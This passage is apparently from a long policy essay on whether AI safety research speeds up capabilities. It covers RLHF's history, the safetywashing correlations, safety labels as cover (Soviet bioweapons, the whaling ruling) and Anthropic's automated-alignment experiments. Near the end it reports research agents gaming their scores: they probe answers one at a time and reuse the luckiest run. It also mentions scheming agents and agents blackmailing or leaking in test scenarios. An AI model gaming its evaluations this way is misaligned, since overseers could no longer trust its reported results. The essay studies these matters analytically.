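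Fu, Dao and colleagues, then mostly at Stanford, used this in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). They worked on state space models, which process long texts with less computation than the attention mechanism in most language models but had performed worse. They tested existing state space models on small artificial tasks, one based on induction heads, and found that the models had trouble recalling earlier words and comparing words across a text. They then designed a layer that could do both, which closed most of the performance gap with attention. Mamba's designers also ran an induction test on their model, a well-known successor from 2023. Several developers have since released language models that combine such layers with attention.

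Interpretability research provided a diagnosis in this case, and engineers developed the solution. Researchers had used recall tasks to study neural networks before anyone described induction heads, so they would probably have reached a similar diagnosis without interpretability. Still, the case shows that explaining how a model works can help people who are not trying to make models safer. The refusal feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, described earlier, is a smaller example.

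### Christiano's defence and the replies

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) remains the case people argue about most, because it preceded ChatGPT. Christiano (2023), who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that the simplest plausible way to align an AI is for people to evaluate what it does and train it accordingly. More ambitious schemes, in which AI systems help people evaluate work they could not judge alone, need the same methods. Before 2017, most of the researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in what might go wrong with it. In his view, building a working version made it possible to study those deeper problems.

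Christiano did not think that work on human feedback had sped up AI progress much. He wrote that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that commercial developers would have turned to human feedback once it mattered to them. He also thought that keeping models hard to use would make people underestimate AI, and that progress would be more abrupt once they realized what it could do. In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

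The replies went to three separate questions, and it helps to keep them apart.

One critic argued that human feedback was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of research investment. Christiano answered that the underlying model had improved a good deal between the two, and that ChatGPT was free, easy to use and designed for conversation. The best comparison offered was between an OpenAI model trained to imitate highly rated answers and its successor, which was trained with full reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen real but modest differences, but commenters on his post pointed out that the two models may also have had different training data.

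The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so badly after its release in early 2023 that he considered it commercially unviable. He guessed that Microsoft had trained it without reinforcement learning from human feedback, while another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it poorly. A third suggestion, which seems more useful to me, is that human feedback may improve a model's good answers only modestly but do more to reduce how often it gives terrible ones. If so, human feedback's main effect was to let companies deploy their models.

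Without safety researchers' work on human feedback, usable language models would probably still have arrived, but somewhat later, and they would have worked somewhat worse at first. One critic noted that, apart from Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own system for training on human feedback by the time of ChatGPT. But Christiano and colleagues had cited work on learning from human ratings going back to at least 2011, and by 2021 other researchers were teaching language models to follow instructions without human preferences, by training them on large collections of existing tasks. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two such collections, contractors preferred InstructGPT, which was trained on human feedback, to the resulting models 78 and 79 percent of the time.

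Another commenter put this to Christiano as a dilemma. If others would have developed human feedback anyway, his work made no difference, and if they would not have, it did harm. Christiano replied that most research mainly makes things happen sooner, and that this matters. That is fair, but it applies to harms as well as benefits. If he sped up human feedback by a year, alignment researchers gained a year to study its problems and companies gained a year to sell it, so the disagreement is about which group used the time better.

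The two sides ended closer together than they began. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised AI investment by 2 to 5 percent, and estimated that without its release, very advanced AI would have come one to four weeks later. The critic estimated eight to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra investment went more directly towards building such AI and had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Both estimates are guesses about ChatGPT as a whole, and the critic attributed about half or more of its effect to human feedback. Both are shorter than the six months that Delaney took as the minimum for Chinese sabotage.

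Christiano thought a better criticism was that people motivated by safety had helped to train language models at all. His own account partly supports this. To test human feedback on language models, his colleagues had to build substantial infrastructure for training and running them while OpenAI was developing GPT-2. This kind of spillover comes from having skilled people on staff and would not show up in any paper's results.

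OpenAI benefited first, with a product that reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Its rivals benefited soon after, because OpenAI had published the method in detail and released the 800,000 step labels from the mathematics experiment. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published in December 2024, described a reward model trained on preference data, much like OpenAI's. China's leading developers therefore got a good part of the benefit for free.

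Developers chose that openness and can choose differently, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report. If a safety technique improved a model by the same amount today but stayed inside one company, it would widen that company's lead instead of becoming common practice.

### What benchmark correlations measure

Histories of single techniques depend on which ones the historian picks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) more systematically examined whether the standard tests of AI safety measure anything that ordinary capability tests do not. The co-authors include Hendrycks and Khoja, so two of the leading advocates of AI deterrence have also supplied much of the evidence that safety labels can mislead.

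The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Using a statistical method called principal component analysis, they combined each model's 12 scores into a single capability score, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among the models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to be less safe. The researchers treated anything below 40 percent as low. For comparison, capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average.

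| What the benchmark is meant to test | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Knowing what is ethical | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Questions used in research on supervising stronger AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safeguards) | Three kinds of attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
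| Behaving ethically in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy test | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A developer could raise its score on any of these just by training a larger model, then present the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and note that it need not be intentional. They also found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks would be distinct from capability. Even the choice of formula can change how closely a benchmark correlates with capability. On the same test, two common measures of calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, correlated with accuracy at 20.1 and 95.5 percent.

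This is good evidence that a high safety score may only reflect a capable model. It is much weaker evidence about spillover, which runs in the other direction, from safety work to capabilities. The figure for ETHICS suggests that more capable models know more about ethics, but that does not mean teaching a model ethics makes it better at physics. Testing that would require applying a safety technique to one model and measuring its capabilities before and after, as Ouyang and colleagues did.

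Some of the figures reflect the benchmark more than the research that uses it. QuALITY tests whether a model understands a long passage, so more capable models score higher. Oversight researchers use it to test whether a weaker judge can get the truth out of a stronger model, which the model's own score does not measure. The strongly negative figures for WMDP are also unsurprising, since the benchmark gives a higher safety score to a model that knows less. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. They left out transparency, anomaly detection and trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model) because these lacked established benchmarks, so the figures do not cover most interpretability work.

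Newer measurements support the general finding but make the details look less stable. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) uses results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with other benchmarks for the same property, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. In one popular bias test, models are told only that two people go to the gym and then asked which of them is strong. A model can fail by assuming it is the man or by reasoning badly, and the test's accuracy scores correlate better with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

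Refusal was an exception. Desai and colleagues found that models which refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and that general ability alone explained neither tendency. They also found that benchmarks scored by an AI judge resembled one another more than benchmarks meant to test the same concept did.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied AI agents, which matter more to a rival than chatbots do. Among about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, general knowledge had a correlation of +0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks (1 is a perfect match). Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44, which would suggest that more knowledgeable agents behave worse. But when the researchers expanded the group to 40 models, this figure shrank to −0.16, a change that could have been due to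 chance. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, vanished with 18.

Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models, most of them long obsolete. The very high and very low correlations they found will probably hold, especially where newer work agrees, but a treaty should not depend on the difference between a correlation of 30 percent and one of 50 percent.

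### How a rival would read the record

A Chinese official advising on whether American alignment research deserves protection would see that an OpenAI alignment team produced the method behind the most successful AI product of its time, using less than 2 percent of the compute spent on training the original model. This happened without any deception, though a developer could also use the safety label dishonestly. Good intentions would therefore not reassure the official much. A high score on a safety benchmark would not help much either, because it might only show that the Americans had trained a more capable model.

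The evidence is less alarming on a closer reading. Even the critic's highest estimate for ChatGPT is under four months, the official's own country now uses the same methods, and the later leap in reasoning came more from rewards based on fixed rules than from grading each step. If the past were a reliable guide, China would lose little by tolerating safety research. But the next spillover could be larger, and it could stay secret. Several of these techniques also improve training, and gains there would matter most to a country already close to automating AI research.

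Some kinds of safety work have raised capabilities more than others. Methods that provide a reward have done so most, because a developer can use them to reward whatever behaviour it likes. Interpretability has helped capabilities in a few cases, with modest effects so far. Work aimed at one particular kind of bad behaviour seems to have raised capabilities least. It includes making models resist jailbreaks, removing dangerous knowledge, and testing for flattery, deception or the pursuit of power. Testing for a failure does not change the model. More capable models also do not reliably do better on these problems, and in several cases they do worse, so a developer cannot easily make progress on them just by making models more capable.

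These kinds of work still help a developer deploy its models. A company that can stop its model from helping criminals can sell it to more people. No benchmark correlation would show this benefit. But a company needs time to turn revenue into a stronger model, and a rival can observe a product launch more easily than a training method.

The exemption proposed earlier is therefore easier to defend for running and inspecting existing models than for further training, which has the worst record of spillover into capabilities.

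## How a safety label can hide a capabilities project

The researchers who developed human feedback and step grading described their work honestly, and it still raised capabilities. A safety exemption would also give developers a reason to lie about their work, because a rival would spare work that it took for safety research and might attack the same work under another name. A rival considering an exemption therefore has to worry both about cover, which is the use of a permitted activity's label to hide a forbidden one, and about honestly described safety work that raises capabilities.

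### Four ways a label can mislead

The simplest way to hide a capabilities project is to give it a false label. For example, a company that wants a better coding model could set up an "oversight group", give it chips and have it train the model. An outsider would see a plausible name and a busy data centre, and the chips and power bill would look the same as they would for honest alignment work. A large team that never publishes safety results might arouse suspicion, but companies also withhold results for innocent reasons.

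A company can hide the capabilities side of a mixed project without lying. Suppose a team trains an AI to catch false claims that computer code works. The same AI can be used to reward another model for writing working code, but the company describes the project only as safety research. Outsiders see real safety researchers publishing accurate papers, but not how many of the chips, or how much of the benefit, went to the coding model.

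An honest safety programme can also gradually become a capabilities project. For example, a team that tests models for deception might find that a more capable model gives clearer results, so it trains one. The product managers like the model and offer a bigger budget for the next. The programme's name, building and most of its staff stay the same, so a two-year-old inspection report still looks accurate to outsiders. Anyone involved may never have decided to break the rules, in which case a spy would find no incriminating memo and a defector would have no secret to reveal.

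A programme may be doing the safety research it claims to do today but be easy to redirect to capabilities work. Its staff know how to train frontier models, and it already has suitable chips and a current model on its machines. An outsider would be right to conclude that it is safety research, but a rival would still worry about how quickly that could change after new orders.

How quickly a safety programme could advance capabilities depends heavily on its compute. As an illustration, suppose training a new frontier model takes nine million chip-days. A programme with 100,000 chips could train one in 90 days, while a programme with 10,000 would need about two and a half years. Both could get a smaller gain much sooner by further training a model they already had.

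### The protective-purposes clause and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention has an exemption that depends on purpose. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office, states may not develop or keep biological agents if the kind or the amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The exemption is sensible, since nobody can test an anthrax vaccine without anthrax, but it means that finding anthrax in a laboratory does not prove a violation. The convention also provided for no inspectors, because American and Soviet negotiators had dropped verification, along with a ban on weapons research, from an earlier British draft.

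The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that the Soviet Union was already violating the treaty's most important provisions when it signed. In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet leadership created Biopreparat, an organisation that developed weapons behind a front of civilian biotechnology. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, writes that it had 52 sites and probably employed at least 50,000 people. He estimates that civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any site.

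What people heard about the institutes depended on their clearance. Neighbours heard that an institute did civilian research, and many employees heard that it was developing defences. Few knew the whole truth. At Vector, a virus institute with a staff of about 4,200, only 30 people were cleared for offensive work. Most of the others could have sincerely told an inspector that they worked on something harmless. This matters for AI because people sometimes assume that a big deception needs thousands of liars.

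Biopreparat was mainly a case of false labelling, but other parts of the Soviet system were less clear-cut. NTI's *Russia's Major Elements of the Soviet BW Program (1973-1992)* (2011) lists a defensive programme called Problem 5 and notes that it is unclear how far it extended into offensive work. The Soviet Union also prepared to redirect work quickly. According to Davis, it planned to produce huge quantities of biological agents if war came, so the stocks on hand would have been a poor guide to how much it could produce.

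Outsiders learned of the programme largely from insiders. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* credits senior scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992 with revealing its full size. British and American experts first visited Biopreparat's sites in January 1991, nearly 19 years after the treaty opened for signature.

The same period also includes an honest claim that failed to convince. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a visit to former weapons laboratories that the Americans were converting to cancer research. He complained that the visit was superficial, and the KGB kept telling Soviet weapons scientists that the United States was still developing such weapons. According to Zilinskas, the Soviet version was that the Americans had closed their government laboratories but moved the work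 to universities and companies, which no visit to the old laboratories could have disproved. Zilinskas thinks such suspicions probably helped supporters of the Soviet programme win over sceptical generals.

Money encouraged mislabelling inside the Soviet Union too. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an influential biochemist, wanted his country to catch up in genetic engineering and persuaded its leaders to fund it as weapons research. He is supposed to have said that nobody would fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though the quotation may be apocryphal. If safety research became the only advanced AI work protected from sabotage, managers would have a similar reason to present whatever they wanted to do as safety research.

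The Soviet case is weaker evidence against a safety exemption than it first appears. The protective-purposes clause did not cause the violation, because the Soviet leadership had decided on a new weapons programme before it signed the treaty. Most of the cover came from ordinary civilian biotechnology, which no workable treaty could have banned. Nobody had the right to inspect Soviet laboratories, so the case cannot show how an exemption with inspections would have worked. It does show that a state can maintain a false label for a very long time when its rival has to rely on spies.

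### The whaling judgment

Japan's whaling in the Antarctic was a public programme with published targets, and a court judged it without uncovering any secret. The international whaling convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" and exempts this whaling from its other rules. Japan stopped commercial whaling in the Antarctic after the 1986–87 season, when a moratorium took effect for it, and began a research programme there the next season. A larger programme, JARPA II, followed in 2005. Its annual targets were about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks, and the meat went on sale. Australia sued in 2010, arguing that this was commercial whaling under another name.

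In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice asked whether Japan's whaling program, JARPA II, involved scientific research, and whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. The court found that the program did involve research, broadly speaking, but that its catch targets were not reasonable for those aims. By twelve votes to four, it ordered Japan to revoke the permits.

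The judges avoided several very hard questions. They did not define scientific research, decide whether Japan's aims were important or its methods the best available, or rely on what officials privately wanted. The full judgment of the International Court of Justice (2014) records Australia's evidence that a Japanese official had spoken in 1983 of making sure that whaling could continue "in some form or another". Under the Court's test, a motive like this does not disqualify a programme, but the research aims alone must justify the whole programme, including the number of whales killed. Japan could also sell the meat, as long as it did not kill extra whales to raise money.

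This approach looks promising for AI because it involves assessing a project's design instead of its developers' intentions. Suppose a company wants an exemption for a project on whether larger models deceive their users more often. It plans to train three new models of different sizes, the largest with four times the training compute of its current best model. Two years later, an outside panel compares the project with its plan.

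| What the judges considered | JARPA II | The invented AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Less harmful methods | No evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales | The company never checked whether existing models could answer the question |
| Scale | About twice as many minke whales as the earlier programme, for largely similar aims | Four times the compute of its current best model, with no explanation of why it needs four |
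| Plan and practice | 103 minke whales killed in 2012–13 against a target of about 850, and no humpbacks in any year | Only the largest of the three models trained |
| Time frame | No end date | No end date |
| Results | Two peer-reviewed papers, neither on the programme's stated aims | Two papers, both about older models |
| Cooperation | Little with other research institutions | No outside testers |

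The invented project fails the test, most obviously because a company that has trained only one size of model cannot compare sizes. The panel can conclude this without knowing whether the managers were dishonest, careless or short of money. The test therefore works quite well for mixed projects and for drift, where intentions are confused or change over time.

Even if the company shows that existing models cannot answer the question, trains all three new ones, lets outsiders test them, publishes the results and stops on time, it ends up with a model trained with four times the compute of its previous best. The project would still pass the whaling test, which compares the scale of an activity with its purpose. That comparison is reasonable when each extra whale killed does a limited amount of harm, but a single well-designed AI experiment can produce exactly the system that a rival fears.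 The test would also pass an honest programme even if its managers could redirect it a week later.

The judges did not assess how important Japan's aims were, so under the same test an AI company could also pick an aim that required whatever it already wanted to build. For example, it could aim to find out how the next generation of models will fail, which is a good research question but requires training those models.

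Applying the test also takes information and time. The judges had a published research plan, annual catch figures, expert witnesses from both sides and an earlier programme for comparison. They ruled more than eight years after JARPA II began. A government alarmed by a training run might have a few weeks and much less evidence.

The judges themselves disagreed about the test. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* argues that the whaling commission's Scientific Committee, not a court, should review research plans. Yusuf also saw a serious flaw in calling the programme scientific research while denying that it was for purposes of research. His first objection also applies to AI, because a review panel would need people who know how to train models, and many of them work for the companies under review. His second is less persuasive, because a project can include genuine research and still be far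 larger than the research requires.

The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 2014-5* (2014) adopted the Court's test for reviewing research permits. Japan started a smaller Antarctic programme in 2015, then left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The judgment therefore had some effect, but only while Japan chose to stay in the treaty.

### Companies founded for safety

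Some frontier AI companies are hard to classify because their founders gave safety as a reason for starting them. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit meant to ensure that advanced AI benefited everyone. In its later charter, it promised to stop competing with a careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. OpenAI has since become one of the largest commercial developers, though it also promised in 2023 to put a fifth of its compute into alignment.

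Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, Anthropic argued that it had to work with frontier models because smaller ones might not show every problem or support every safety method. It has also argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. A position at the frontier also gives a company revenue for research and some influence over regulation and its competitors' behavior.

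Critics reply that safety researchers can need access to frontier models without needing to build the best one. The experiments on older Claude models showed that researchers can learn a great deal without a new frontier model. Critics add that another strong competitor pushes all the others to move faster, and that any company can say somebody worse would take its place. Anthropic can answer that, as a small institute renting someone else's model, it could not have studied Mythos 5's misbehaviour or changed how later models were trained. That is a fair point about access to training, but it does not show that the benefits outweigh the effect on the race, which nobody has measured.

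Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, explaining in a 2023 statement that it did not want to speed up AI progress. But it released Claude commercially in March 2023, once competitors had narrowed the gap, and a year later it announced that Claude 3 Opus beat its competitors on most common tests. Some people who followed the company said they had understood that it would not push the frontier forward, although it had published no binding promise to that effect. A rival watching in 2022 would have been right that Claude was being held back for safety research, but would also have had good reason to expect that Anthropic might later release it.

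Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever started with two colleagues in 2024, is an even harder case. Its only planned product is a safe superintelligence, and its founders said they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. A supporter could accurately call the whole company a safety project, yet under MAIM, rivals would threaten to sabotage what it is trying to build. A safety exemption based on a project's declared purpose would therefore protect a company that needs close scrutiny.

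### How the two countries read safety claims

The American and Chinese governments have not said much in public about whether they believe each other's claims about AI safety, but what they have said suggests little trust. In May 2024 they met in Geneva to discuss the risks of AI. The US said afterward that its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. Neither account shows that officials thought the other side's safety research was a front.

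American officials have been more open about suspecting their own companies. Vice President J. D. Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that when a large established company asks for safety regulation, officials should consider whether the rules would serve the public or the company. Vance was concerned about commercial advantage, not hidden weapons work. Still, the American government can hardly expect the Chinese government to take American companies' safety arguments at face value if it does not do so itself.

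The clearest statements of mutual distrust come from commentators. Hendrycks and Khoja expect rivals to distrust promises of peaceful use, and they assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the strategic importance of AI as American ones. They have also collected remarks that a suspicious foreign reader could cite as evidence. Amodei wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help to make better AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, imagined doing ten years of research in a year or even a month. These are the views of company executives, not American policy, but a Chinese analyst could reasonably ask why a safety programme at either company should count as separate from that ambition.

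An American analyst could ask similar questions about China. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, notes in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that leading Chinese AI companies have close ties to the state, which can require their help at any time. A Chinese laboratory's safety team could be sincere and still have to hand over its work to the state. Arnold adds that many Chinese companies publish their models, which makes them more transparent. Anyone can test a published model, but testing reveals little about why the company trained it or what the company has kept back.

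### Arnold's observability problem

Arnold mainly argues that states cannot see each other's AI progress well enough for MAIM to work safely. A state can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on new algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data. Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said that DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 had surprised them. Progress may also come too fast for intelligence agencies to follow and be spread across many sites. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models.

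States can misjudge a rival's AI project in either direction. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage a bid for superintelligence, but China is only building a national cloud service. In the other, American spies miss a powerful new model design until it is too late. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want states to learn to tell destabilizing projects from acceptable use, but Arnold doubts that either government would do so accurately and in time. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions the assumption that great powers would recognise the last threshold before superintelligence. Wildeford adds that even when a developer works in the open, a rival may find it too difficult to judge how threatening the developer's AI is.

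Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that communication and verification would reduce the danger. This is a reasonable defence of deterrence, but it gives less support to a safety exemption, which would require a rival to judge a developer's purpose. Purpose is even harder to observe than capability, which anyone with a copy of the system can at least test. A developer's purpose depends partly on its future plans, which can change while its hardware stays the same.

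An exemption based on purpose would also create a new kind of mistake. In Arnold's example, the spies fail to notice the new design, but with an exemption they might notice it and leave it alone because it came from an interpretability team. This is plausible because research on induction heads helped engineers improve state space models. Arnold also expects states to spread false information that understates their progress, to protect themselves from sabotage. Calling a project safety research would be an easy way to do this.

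A developer could try to prove its honesty by opening its records, but Arnold notes that spying to monitor a rival differs little from spying to catch up with it. Records that would show whether a training run was really for alignment would also show how to do the training. Stronger evidence therefore gives away more, unless inspectors can find a way to check it without passing it on.

Doubt about a safety label would matter most in a crisis. A state that believes its rival is close to a breakthrough can either attack or wait for better information, and Arnold argues that it could lose everything if it fails to respond to a real threat. A frightened government would therefore be tempted to treat a safety programme it was unsure about as a threat. The label would give the programme much less protection in a crisis than in calm periods, when an attack was unlikely anyway.

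A rival would have less to fear from a mistaken judgement if the exemption also limited the programme's size. In the invented example, a rival that wrongly trusted a programme with 10,000 chips would have about two and a half years to discover its mistake before the programme could train a new frontier model. If the programme had 100,000 chips, the rival would have three months. Better algorithms would shorten both periods, as DeepSeek's success suggests, so a limit that seemed safe when governments agreed on it could become too generous even if the programme added no chips.

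## Plans to automate alignment research and what they have achieved

AI agents have begun to do safety research, so a programme with few people and few chips may soon be able to do far more of it than a programme that size could before. Several AI developers hope to build systems that can do most alignment research, then check the systems' output and use them to align stronger successors. If this works, safety research might keep pace with capabilities, and a promise not to disrupt it would be much more valuable.

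*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version of the plan before criticising it. A developer starts with an agent that it has good reason to believe is not scheming, meaning not covertly pursuing a goal of its own. This agent and human researchers work out how to align a somewhat stronger agent, then estimate the probability that the stronger agent is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the developer uses the new agent to help align the next one. People do less of the research in each round and hand over the main responsibility once agents are better than they are at all of it.

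A rival might regard such a chain of handovers as intelligence recursion, whatever its purpose. The chain also works only if every handover is sound. If each had an independent 95 percent chance of being sound, the chance that ten in a row were all sound would be only about 60 percent.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and gave it four years to solve alignment for superintelligent AI. The team planned to first work out how to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research at about human level, and then use it to solve the rest. Leike discussed this approach in episode 24 of AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research.

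OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This meant a fifth of what the company had secured by mid-2023, excluding anything it acquired later, so the promise was less generous than it sounded. If OpenAI's compute had doubled every year, the promised amount would have been a tenth of the total after one year and a fortieth after three.

OpenAI apparently never gave the team even the compute it had promised, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who spoke to Fortune (2024). Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. The episode is a warning for any agreement that requires companies to devote a share of their compute to safety. OpenAI's pledge had no public schedule, and outsiders learned what had happened to it only because insiders spoke to the press.

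The plan continued after the team disbanded. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he helped run one of the experiments described below. Anthropic now writes that it might want Claude to align its stronger successors directly, once Claude is better at alignment research than the best people. OpenAI has set goals for automating AI research in general. In October 2025, Sam Altman said the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

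### Anthropic's experiments

In 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI to put a model through simulated conversations and look for misaligned behaviour. In 2026 the company gave AI agents the harder job of finding ways to train misbehaviour out of models.

In April Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to work on a problem that the Superalignment team had introduced in 2023, which is how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. People will face the same difficulty when they supervise AI that is smarter than they are. In the experiment, a small model judged which of two chat answers was better and often got it wrong. A larger model had to learn the task from these unreliable judgements. The researchers scored each method by the share of the performance gap that it recovered:

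share recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, and the student would be right 80 percent of the time if it were trained on correct labels. A method that recovers 0.23 of the gap brings the student to 64.6 percent, and one that recovers 0.97 brings it to 79.4 percent.

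In the second experiment, in August, Chen and colleagues searched for ways to reduce ten alignment failures in small models. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure, and 28 experienced safety researchers proposed methods for comparison. In a test closer to the full plan, Chen and colleagues then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten failures together in an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly stronger than Sonnet 5 and had not yet received most of its alignment training.

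| | Weak supervision | Ten failures in small models | Ten failures in a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
| Human baseline | Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods | 28 researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods | Anthropic's own full alignment training of Opus 4.8 |
| Baseline score | 0.23 of the gap recovered | On deception, 20% of the gap to a perfect score closed, averaged over six researchers | 72% of the gap closed |
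| Agents' score | 0.97 | 85% on deception, and between 26% and 96% across the ten failures | 65% |
| Time and cost | Five days, 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 | Up to 48 hours per agent, at about $4 an hour for use of the model | About 60 hours |
| Outside the test | Of two methods, one worked on both mathematics and code and the other only on mathematics; another attempt gave no clear gain in Anthropic's production training | Improved on an unseen benchmark for all ten failures, and also worked on larger models | Nobody tested whether the gains survive further reinforcement learning |

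The comparisons with human researchers overstate the agents' advantage. If the two researchers in the April experiment worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the agents' time. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, that work would have cost about $17,000, slightly less than the agents cost, though the agents got much further in less than a week.

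In the August experiment, the human researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could test an idea, see its score and try again. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat. The 85 and 20 percent figures on deception compare the agents' best work with the average human proposal. Anthropic adds that the best human proposal came much closer, and that the agents' best method performed 20 percent better than it. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct contest. They suggest that people should choose what to measure, let agents find promising methods, and then refine those methods.

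Still, running five agents for the full 48 hours cost less than $1,000 in model use. At that price, a laboratory could run such a search for every new failure it found, which could change how this research is done. The small models involved would fit easily within the compute limits discussed earlier.

Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 is the most relevant to the plan. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, and the best needed only about 2,400 training examples, which Sonnet 5 built from simple templates and public datasets. But Sonnet 5 was working to improve the model's score on Petri audits, and the final comparison with the released Opus 4.8 also used Petri audits, while Anthropic's own training presumably had many other aims. The step in capability from Sonnet 5 to Opus 4.8 was also very small, from 156 to 158 on the research group Epoch AI's general capability index. The result is encouraging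 for a chain of small steps, but it does not show how large a step could safely be.

This last experiment also needed a stronger model to align. If deterrence stopped all training of new frontier models, agents could keep looking for remedies in existing models, but they would have no successors to practise aligning. Developers who want the whole plan exempted are therefore asking rivals to tolerate a series of new frontier models.

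### Which parts of the research loop AI can do

Research is a loop in which someone chooses a question, proposes an idea, runs an experiment and judges the result, which usually raises another question.

AI agents are best at running experiments. In Anthropic's studies, they needed little help to write the code, train the models, read the logs and start again. Wen and colleagues found that the agents did worse when people prescribed a fixed sequence of steps. When the agents organised their own work, they tended to try a quick test that used little compute first, and to start a full training run only if the test succeeded.

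The agents also propose good ideas, at least for problems with a clear score, but from a narrow range. In April, agents given no direction settled on a few approaches, and they progressed much faster when each started in a different area. In August, agents that started from an experienced researcher's idea did no better than those that chose their own. The later agents used a newer model and worked on different problems, so it is hard to say how much of this change was progress. The later agents mostly refined what they found in the literature. For sycophancy, meaning flattery and undue agreement with the user, 98 percent of their proposals used a single published technique. When Chen and colleagues accepted only unusual methods, behaviour in the audits improved for power seeking but worsened for sycophancy.

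In both experiments, people still chose which failures to study, decided which benchmarks measured them well and left out failures that nobody could yet score. According to Wen and colleagues, designing evaluations is replacing proposing and executing ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research, because an agent will pursue whatever score it is given to optimize.

How well AI can judge results depends on the kind of result. A computer can compare two scores, but the agents in the April experiment found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the overall score to work out which answers were correct. Others kept reusing the luckiest training run. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see which worked.

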